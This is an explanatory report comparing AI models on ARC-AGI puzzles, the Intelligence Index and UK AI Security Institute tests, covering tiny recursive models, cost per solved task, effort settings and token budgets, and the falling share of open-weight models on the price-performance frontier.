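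TRM therefore has few parameters but uses a lot of computation. At two operations per parameter per cell, 336 passes over a 900-cell grid take about 4.2 trillion operations. TRM repeats this for 1,000 rotated, mirrored, shifted and recoloured versions of each puzzle and takes the most common answer, which brings the total to about 4.2 quadrillion. A 70-billion-parameter model could write about 30,000 tokens with the same number of operations. This estimate excludes training, which took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips.

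Making the network larger didn't help. On a set of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 training puzzles, a two-layer network scored 87.4%. A four-layer network scored 79.5% with half as many updates to z, which kept the amount of computation similar. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network overfits, memorising the few training examples instead of learning a general method. If so, the small network does better partly because there is so little training data.

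The table shows the scores that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports for recursive models and for language models of the time.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
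| Grok 4, reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM beat three of the four language models, but not Grok 4. The comparison favours the recursive models, because their scores come from public puzzles while o3-mini's come from hidden ones. When ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it scored 9 points lower than its developers had reported. A similar drop would put TRM at about 36%, level with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

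### What produced the hierarchical model's score

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports official HRM scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered.

HRM's two-speed design contributed little to its score. The researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With the same number of parameters and no tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM.

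The outer loop, in which the model revises its prediction, mattered much more. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the one-round score. But most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Extra rounds at test time added less, so HRM is weaker evidence for inference scaling than its design suggests.

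Training on the test puzzles' examples accounted for most of the score. HRM was trained on 960 puzzles, 400 of which came from the public evaluation and included the examples but not the answers. When the researchers trained HRM on only those 400, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. They concluded that HRM's method is essentially test-time training without earlier training on other data.

That makes it similar to CompressARC, an even smaller system with 76,000 parameters. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, CompressARC starts with random parameters for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, assuming that the simplest rule that fits the examples is probably the right one. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize expected HRM to score about the same as CompressARC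 if HRM also trained on each puzzle separately, but did not test this.

HRM must be trained on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle. Its input is a single grid plus a label that identifies the puzzle and the transformation applied to it. The input doesn't include the puzzle's other examples, so the model's parameters must already contain the rule. TRM works the same way, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a wrong or blank label reduced TRM's accuracy to zero.

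These labels also make TRM larger than its parameter count of 7 million suggests. TRM learns 512 numbers for each label, and 960 puzzles in 1,000 versions can need up to 960,000 labels, or about 490 million numbers. The parameter count can't include all of these. They take little computation because the model uses only one label at a time, but the system still has to learn and store them.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that voting across 1,000 versions of each puzzle also added 10.75 points to TRM's score. ARC Prize found that HRM reached nearly its full score with only 300 versions and came within 4% of it with 30.

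### What each solved puzzle cost in 2025

The model that won ARC Prize 2025 was larger than TRM but still small by frontier standards. NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, competing as NVARC, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model and scored 24.03% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. They built on the ARChitects' test-time training and generated many synthetic puzzles to train the model beforehand. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and a team called MindsAI, which also used test-time training, came third with 12.64%.

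Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The start-up Poetiq raised the score to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with software that makes a model check and revise its answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq then reached 75% on public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 each.

The next table compares these systems by cost per success. Eric Pang's program search uses a language model to build up a library of Python programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists total costs of $252 for TRM and $476 for Pang's system, which the table divides by 120 puzzles.

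| System, 2025 | Puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters | Hidden | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hidden | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq | Public | 75% | Under $8 | Under $11 |
| Pang's program search | Hidden | 26% | $3.97 | $15 |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | Public | 7.8% | $2.10 | $27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq | Hidden | 54% | $31 | $57 |
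| HRM, 27 million parameters | Hidden | 2% | $1.68 | $84 |

The two smallest models were not the cheapest. Gemini 3 Pro solved about four times as many puzzles as TRM at less than half the cost per puzzle. But the prices cover different things. HRM's includes all of its training, and TRM's probably does too, while NVARC's $0.20 excludes training done before the contest. Google's price is what customers pay to use a model it has already trained, and Google can spread the training cost over many other uses.

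Tiny models can also be much cheaper than these two. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch. The whole run cost 67 cents and took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt spent $40,000 to score 43% on ARC-AGI-1, using a language model to write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's puzzles were hidden and Vakde's were public, and ARC Prize hasn't matched the two sets for difficulty, but the choice of puzzles alone can't explain a cost difference that large.

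Frontier models could score much higher, at greater expense. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in late 2024 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. Spending a hundred times as much halved its errors. None of the tiny models in these comparisons reached 76%.

### Results in 2026

Tiny models improved over the following year. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports scores of 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for its own model, and 53.8% and 16.0% for the Universal Reasoning Model, another recursive design. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a public-leaderboard score of 35.69% in the ARC-AGI-2 contest for a model with 76 million parameters and no earlier training. That score is well above the winning score of 2025, and the model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the 2025 winner.

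General models improved much more. GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 by April 2026, according to the *ARC-AGI-2* page in TAAFT's directory of AI models. In the 2026 contest, which required systems to run offline on limited hardware, four teams passed 85% and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

One of the top-ranked entries used a large general model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, then removed some of them and stored many of the rest at three bits each. Several agents then wrote, tested and revised programs to transform the grids. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips.

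This is close to an equal-compute comparison, because the 76-million-parameter model was on the same leaderboard and had the same hardware limits. The larger model led by more than 51 points. Compression let it run within those limits, which removed one of the tiny models' main advantages.

Writing programs also makes good use of a general model, because a program that fails to reproduce the examples is certainly wrong and the system can discard it without using another model to judge it. A program can still fit three examples and fail on the question, just as Stroebl and colleagues' faulty programs passed their tests. But most wrong rules don't fit all the examples, so the rate of false acceptances is low.

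### Specialists and general models

TRM's result shows that a tiny model can outscore a far larger one on a hard reasoning test. The language models could read the same examples in their prompts, so TRM had no extra information about the puzzles. The approach also works on other puzzles. TRM solved 85.3% of a set of large mazes, on which DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini all scored zero. *hitori-hrm*, a 27-million-parameter HRM trained on a Japanese number puzzle, solved 94.7% to 100% of the puzzles in each of five hard groups. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved none of the 25 puzzles used to compare them with it, even with extended reasoning.

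However, each of these successes required a separate training run. The TRMs trained on Sudoku and ARC puzzles can't solve mazes. The best design can also differ by puzzle. The design that scored 87.4% on Sudoku, which replaces attention with a simpler mechanism, scored zero on mazes even when trained on them. The language models in these comparisons had no special training for Sudoku or Hitori, and can also write essays and fix software. A model that can run code could probably write an ordinary Sudoku solver, but the comparisons didn't allow for that.

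A program can score well on a single puzzle format without a general ability to reason, or even a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that searches for rules using hand-written pattern recognisers. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, compared with TRM's 7.8% at a far higher price. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two systems solved partly different puzzles.

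The objection also applies to frontier models, though less strongly. Chollet and colleagues argue that these models' reasoning still depends on how well their training data covers a subject, and that this has led to new forms of benchmark contamination. Some of frontier models' progress on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore come from familiarity with the format. Unlike TRM, which has no other abilities, a frontier model would still be useful for other tasks without that advantage.

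The 2025 results also don't show that tiny models benefit more from test-time training than larger ones. NVARC applied it to a model nearly 600 times the size of TRM and solved three times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even though it was tested on hidden ones. NVARC's synthetic training puzzles explain some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that larger models can use the method too.

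Training a tiny model at test time requires correct examples of the task, known ways to vary those examples without making them inconsistent, and answers in a fixed format. Ordinary work rarely provides all three. Rotating a grid puzzle gives another valid puzzle, but there is no equally simple way to turn one software bug or legal question into a thousand. A company with a narrow, repetitive task that meets these conditions might still find a tiny model the cheapest choice.

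ARC-AGI-3 removes the first condition, because a new game comes with no solved examples and an agent has to act to collect evidence about the rules. The community leaderboard has no ARC-AGI-3 score for HRM or TRM, and Frieder's entry trained no parameters on the test games. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and saved the rules they confirmed to files. This raised the score to 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours.

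Frontier models also depend heavily on such record-keeping. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard setup that lets it keep notes. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with that setup by December, and 100% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. The score rose because the model no longer had to reconstruct its earlier reasoning from notes.

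## A small model that reasons at length against larger models at ordinary settings

A tiny puzzle solver can't write a report or fix software, so a company that wants to spend less usually considers letting a cheaper general model work for longer. One example is Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines launched on 5 November 2026 with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on the Intelligence Index, level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort and close to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. Inkling 2 Small wrote about 150,000 output tokens per task, compared with 99,000 for Gemini and 31,000 for Claude. Its listed cost per task was still lower, at $1.18 compared with $7.77 for Gemini and $10.02 for Claude.

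Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, below Opus and Fable, and Flash is one of Google's cheaper lines, so neither is a flagship.

The index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Six of them, which make up 70% of the weight, let the model use tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks, revised three and dropped three others. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 58 before and after this change. But Inkling-Small, the predecessor of Inkling 2 Small, scored 40 on an older version of the index and scores 13 on the new one.

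### Where Inkling 2 Small leads and trails

| Benchmark | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects), rating | 1527 | 1439 | 1203 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 25% | 11% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 30% | – |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 56% | – | 65% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (facts), net score | 16 | 19 | 23 |

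The office-work ratings, like chess ratings, are based partly on head-to-head comparisons. An 88-point lead over Claude would normally mean winning about 62% of comparisons against it.

The two coding results point in opposite directions, and training may explain why. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes training the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, many of them graded on how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed. Those criteria are close to what FrontierCode rewards. Terminal-Bench checks only whether the tests pass and covers a wider range of command-line work.

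With twice the parameters and four times the tokens, Inkling 2 Small showed barely more factual knowledge than Inkling-Small. On AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions answered without tools, it got 34% right, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from −9 to 16 because it was much better at declining to guess, attempting only 53% of the questions instead of 77%. Those figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to 18%.

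### What the price difference consists of

Thinking Machines charges $1 per million output tokens for Inkling 2 Small, and Anthropic charges $10 for Sonnet 5.5. At those prices, Inkling 2 Small's 150,000 output tokens cost 15 cents and Sonnet 5.5's 31,000 cost 31 cents. Inkling 2 Small's output therefore costs about half as much, even though it is almost five times as long.

Most of the cost is for input. Each time an agent runs a command or opens a file, it has to process the conversation so far before deciding what to do next. Developers heavily discount text that the system has already processed and stored, but there is so much input that it still makes up about $1.03 of Inkling 2 Small's $1.18.

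The $10.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks too high for medium effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) lists prices for new and stored input that are both 6.7 times Thinking Machines' prices. To cost $10.02 with a similar mix of new and stored input, Sonnet would have had to read about 40% more than Inkling 2 Small while writing a fifth as much. Claude Opus 5.5, whose output tokens cost twice as much as Sonnet's, costs only $0.98 per task at low effort.

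The figure may be the cost at maximum effort. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that Sonnet 5.5 at that setting used more output tokens per task than any model the firm had seen. If Claude's input tokens scaled in proportion to its output tokens, it would cost roughly $1.70 per task at medium effort. Inkling 2 Small would still be cheaper, but only by about a third.

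Cost per task also differs from cost per success. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* explains that the firm adds up the price of all the tokens in each benchmark, divides by the number of tasks and weights the result as in the index, so failed attempts count the same as successful ones.

### Extra tokens or a better model

Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points more than Inkling-Small, but its higher token use was only one of several changes. It has 2.2 times as many total parameters and 1.4 times as many active ones. With more active parameters and four times as many tokens, it does nearly six times as much arithmetic to generate its output. Thinking Machines Lab also credits improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pre-training and a large reinforcement learning run.

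Even the token counts aren't strictly comparable, because the new model splits text differently. A post on a Korean developer forum, *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small* (2026), found that the same Korean passage took about 31% more tokens with the new model than with Inkling-Small. The difference for English, the main language of the index, could be smaller or larger.

A clean test would run the new model at about 37,000 tokens per task and the old one at 150,000. Without that test, other models give a rough idea of what extra tokens can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gains 14 points on the index when it goes from low to maximum effort and writes 5.3 times as many tokens. A similar increase in tokens could therefore account for much of Inkling 2 Small's 18-point gain.

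But Inkling-Small would probably not have gained as much from the same token allowance. It scored 5% on both FrontierCode and AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, while Inkling 2 Small scored 25% and 46%. An agent that makes a mistake early and doesn't notice can use any number of tokens continuing from it. Training on long coding tasks gave Inkling 2 Small practice at making use of a long run, much as reasoning training did for the version of Llama in Wang and colleagues' study. So the gain probably came from the extra tokens and the better training together, and can't be divided into a separate share for each.

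### Raising the frontier model's effort

The next table adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger models at different settings. The scores for GPT-6 Astra, whose default setting is medium, come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Lead over Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | $1.18 | – |
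| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | about $1.60 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 52 | – | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 55 | – | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 35 | – | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 | 24 |

The cost for Astra at low effort is an estimate based on the ratio between its low-effort and max-effort costs on an earlier version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) measured in September at $0.82 and $3.26. The scores come from two slightly different versions of the new index, so a difference of a point or two means little.

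Inkling 2 Small scores below both flagships, even at their lowest settings. Opus 5.5 at low effort scores 4 points more and costs 20 cents less. Raising Opus to maximum effort increases its lead to 27 points, though at ten times the cost. The favourable comparison with Claude therefore depended on choosing Sonnet and running it at medium effort. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than twice the 30% that Artificial Analysis measured at medium effort. The two used different setups, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

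Astra gains less and less from extra effort. From low to medium, its output over the whole index grows from 10.3 million to 18.2 million tokens and its score rises by 9 points. Tripling that output to 54.3 million tokens adds only 5 points and increases the average time per task from 6.6 to 19.2 minutes. A cheaper model is therefore more likely to match a flagship's maximum score than a straight-line projection would suggest, provided that its own score hasn't levelled off first.

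GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scores 3 points higher than Astra at its default effort, and probably costs less. Astra's lead shrinks from 8 points when both models use low effort to 2 when both use maximum effort. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points from low to maximum effort, while the more expensive Opus 5.5 gains 23.

These are the best results so far for the idea that cheaper models gain more from inference scaling, but they compare models at the same settings rather than the same number of tokens. Sonnet's record token use suggests that "max" means a longer run for the cheaper model. Sol also came out almost four weeks after Astra and may have benefited from newer training. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, so Sol, though certainly cheap, may not be small.

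An earlier OpenAI model shows a similar gain at a lower price level. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (Benjamin Dichter, August 2026) compares several models on an older version of the index. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 33.9 at low effort and 50.1 at xhigh, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 at max. Raising Luna's effort closed 16 of the 27 points between them. Sol's score comes from its highest setting, so it is a harder target than a default score, but the comparison doesn't show how much Sol gained from effort.

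All of these gaps depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in October, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings grew from 10 points to 20. The lead of the best closed model over Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model from an open-weight developer, grew from 3 points to 12. The models were the same, but the new tests left more room for strong models and long runs to show an advantage.

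### Ten hours on the same tasks

Thinking Machines Lab ran its own comparison on 69 tasks that involve optimising kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. It gave each model up to ten hours per task and made four independent attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved, average attempt | Solved in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 64 |
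| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.25 | 62 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 54.25 | – |

With hours to work, Inkling 2 Small trailed Astra by fewer than nine tasks. DeepSeek's model gained the most from repeated attempts. It was nearly eight tasks behind Astra on an average attempt, but only one behind when a task counted as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded. Astra gained nothing from repeated attempts. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since Astra had at most six tasks left to solve.

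The company also reports the area under each model's curve of tasks solved over time, from which the average solution time can be calculated. Astra took about 13 minutes on average for the tasks it solved, Inkling 2 Small about 53 minutes and Opus 5.5 about 100. Opus solved more tasks, and the extra ones were probably harder, so the averages don't show that Inkling 2 Small was faster than Opus on the same task. Astra's solutions came much earlier than Inkling 2 Small's, so the gap between the two would have been much larger if the test had stopped after half an hour.

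The kernel test favours long runs more than most work does, because a model can easily check each change by timing its program, then try again. Thinking Machines also chose the test for its own product launch. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which involves complete scientific workflows, the company reports 5.7% for Inkling 2 Small, while Artificial Analysis measured 63% for Astra at max.

### Models that fit on one computer

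Inkling 2 Small is far too large for a home computer, since its weights take up almost 300 GB even at four bits each. The weights also weren't public when Artificial Analysis tested the model. Thinking Machines Lab offered it only through its own platform, Tinker, and planned to release the weights the following week under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, once outside testers had finished checking the model's safety. According to the Korean forum post, the weights were not yet on Hugging Face on 7 November.

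Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is a more realistic choice for one person. At four bits it needs about 14 GB, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. At xhigh effort it scores 20 on the index, 15 points below Opus 5.5 at low effort and 32 below Astra at its default setting. Nanbeige4.3-33B, an open-weight model, also scores 20. It is better than Qwen at command-line work but has weaker factual knowledge. Neither model was compressed to four bits for these scores, and doing so could lower them.

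Inkling-Small scores 7 points less than Qwen3.8 27B, although it has ten times as many parameters. Both models can reason at length, so newer or better training must have made up for Qwen's much smaller size. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, released with open weights in November, also scores 20. It is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times, so like the Tiny Recursive Model it does more computation per parameter.

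Owners of such models don't pay by the token, so their limit is time. At an assumed 40 tokens a second, a run as long as Inkling 2 Small's average of 150,000 tokens would take more than an hour, while Astra at maximum effort takes 19 minutes for a task and scores nearly three times as high.

### Who sells the best model at each price

Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compares models across a range of prices instead of in a few chosen pairs. For each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of what a task cost with GPT-5 at high effort, it finds the most capable model within that budget. At the end of October, that model was open-weight for 3% of the budgets, down from 41% at the end of June.

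The budgets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the budget counts equally. The 41% means that open-weight models were the best choice over a roughly tenfold range of budgets. The 3% covers a range whose top is less than 20% above its bottom, such as 1 cent to just under 1.2 cents.

The measure is volatile because it counts only the best model at each price. Five of the 21 models on Village's October frontier still had open weights, but most of them were the best for only a small part of the price range before a slightly more expensive closed model overtook them. An open model that scores one point below a closed one at the same price isn't counted, even though many customers wouldn't notice the difference.

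| Date | Budgets where an open-weight model was best |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7% |
| September 2025 | 52% |
| December 2025 | 30% |
| March 2026 | 26% |
| June 2026 | 41% |
| September 2026 | 20% |
| October 2026 | 3% |

The share has recovered from below 10% before. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp alone was the best choice at nearly half of all budgets in the week of its release in September 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best choice at nearly a third in June 2026. Each time, closed developers responded by releasing cheaper models, and the share fell by about half or more within a quarter. The October share is the lowest Village has measured, but another strong release from DeepSeek could quickly raise it again.

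Village sells a data-analysis service that customers can use inside Claude and ChatGPT. Its post presents the study as a sample of what the service can do and invites readers to sign up, so Village benefits from a dramatic result. Still, it publishes its method and the results of changing it. If the range runs from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost, the open-weight share is 16% instead of 3%, mainly because tiny open models win at the cheapest end.

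Artificial Analysis reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which finds that OpenAI holds most of the frontier for score against cost per task and shares it only with Anthropic and Meta. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi have no models on it. The two results aren't fully independent, because Village builds its estimates from public benchmark results and evaluators' measured costs.

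Both analyses use the prices customers pay for hosted models. Someone with idle hardware may run an open-weight model for less, and a hospital or government that can't send its data to an outside company may not be able to use a closed one.

### The cheap models of closed developers

The models that displaced open-weight ones in Village's analysis were mainly GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, not flagships. At maximum effort, Terra costs $0.96 per task on the Intelligence Index, less than Inkling 2 Small, and scores 42% on FrontierCode, compared with 25% for Inkling 2 Small. Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort scores 36 on the index, above every model whose weights were public in late October.

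Village suggests three reasons. First, a developer with a frontier model can train cheaper models on its output, but its terms of service generally forbid competitors from doing so. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 only two weeks after Opus 5.5. Second, closed developers sell whole families of models, and GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models held 11 of the 21 places on the frontier. Third, companies that serve very large numbers of customers may be able to run models more cheaply. Village didn't test any of these explanations. The first has the most support from other work, since training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a larger effect on Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model than search did.

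Developers also set prices for business reasons, so a cheaper task doesn't necessarily use less computation. OpenAI halved its token prices between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. A week later it raised the discount on stored input from 90% to 95%, according to Artificial Analysis's September review of GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents mostly reread stored text, so this halved the price of much of what they process. A developer can use such cuts to win customers from a rival that has no other product to cover its costs.

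Cheap closed models are also improving quickly. In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 points at roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. It scored 26 points more than Inkling 2 Small and cost less, within two weeks of that model's launch. By then the frontier had also advanced, as GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than its predecessor and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first. Dichter found that the cost of one level of capability fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to 2.2 cents by August.

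Cheap models can therefore catch up with flagships while open-weight models fall behind, as happened in autumn 2026. The difference affects who controls the capability. Sonnet 5.5's hacking abilities were comparable to those of Opus 5, so it became the first Sonnet model that Anthropic launched with the kind of safeguards against cyberattacks it had developed for its most capable models. Customers pay less for those abilities but still reach them through Anthropic's servers, where the safeguards apply.

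## UK government tests of older and newer models at rising token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens for a single task and recorded their progress along the way. These tests show much more of how scores rise with token use than most product comparisons, which use only one or two effort settings per model. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, most clearly on cybersecurity tasks.

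### Keeping a model working for 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint experiment with the security company Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

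These budgets include the history that an agent rereads at every step. With an average history of 100,000 tokens, an agent would use 50 million tokens in about 500 steps. A long run also outgrows the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. AISI handles this with compaction. When the history becomes too long, the model writes a summary of its earlier steps, and the software replaces those steps with the summary. The run can then continue, but the model loses any detail the summary leaves out.

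In July, AISI published results from a wider range of tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026, none open-weight. They ran only two of the models on all seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Most tokens per run | Usual published limit | Average gain beyond that limit |
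|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 10 million | 0.9–7.3 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 30 million | 0.5–16 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 |
| AISI's narrow security tasks | 71 | 50 million | – | – |
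| The Last Ones (simulated network) | 1 | 100 million | – | – |

Where the usual limit is a range, the last column starts from its upper end.

Each model made five runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. On the five public benchmarks, the researchers did this twice, once telling the model whether each answer was correct and once only acknowledging it. On the security tasks, the model always learned whether it had succeeded. A binary task counted as solved once the model submitted a correct answer, even if it later submitted a different one, so these curves cannot fall.

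### Where the extra tokens helped

In the March experiment, the models AISI tested solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Runs at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

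Defensive security work may benefit less from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, rose with the budget, but results on a benchmark of defensive investigations did not meaningfully improve.

On the two software benchmarks, AISI reports gains of about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which an evaluator who stopped at 1 million would miss. The table shows much smaller gains because it starts from the highest published limits, which already allow 7 million or 16 million tokens. An evaluator who used those limits would miss almost nothing on these two benchmarks.

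Every model's HealthBench score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that it can check little of its work on medical questions. McFadyen and colleagues also consider other explanations, including missing knowledge and the grading model's limitations.

The feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they were not. The larger gain depends on a perfect verifier, as in Balachandran and colleagues' experiments.

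### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI also summarises its security results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and found the length at which that rate is 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

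In the July sweep, AISI compared horizons at two budgets:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| Estimated current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |

The difference between the two rows grows from 1 hour 20 minutes to 10 hours, but the frontier model's lead as a ratio increases only from 3 to 3.5, because the other model also improved a lot.

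The widening is clearer over a longer period. For models released over the previous year, the frontier's growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents ...* reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one.

At 79 days per doubling, the middle of the first range, the frontier horizon doubles 4.6 times in a year, growing about 25-fold. A trend 60% steeper gives 7.4 doublings, or growth of about 170-fold. A frontier model's lead over one released a year earlier would then be about seven times as large at the higher budget. The extra tokens also lengthen the frontier model's own horizon about sevenfold, so they would hardly lengthen the year-old model's. This probably exaggerates the contrast, because McFadyen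 and colleagues found that success on the security tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models tested, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

The choice of models affects the trend about as much as the token budget does. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months (about 143 days), also at 2.5 million tokens. That estimate used data going back to late 2024 and didn't include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both did much better than it predicted.

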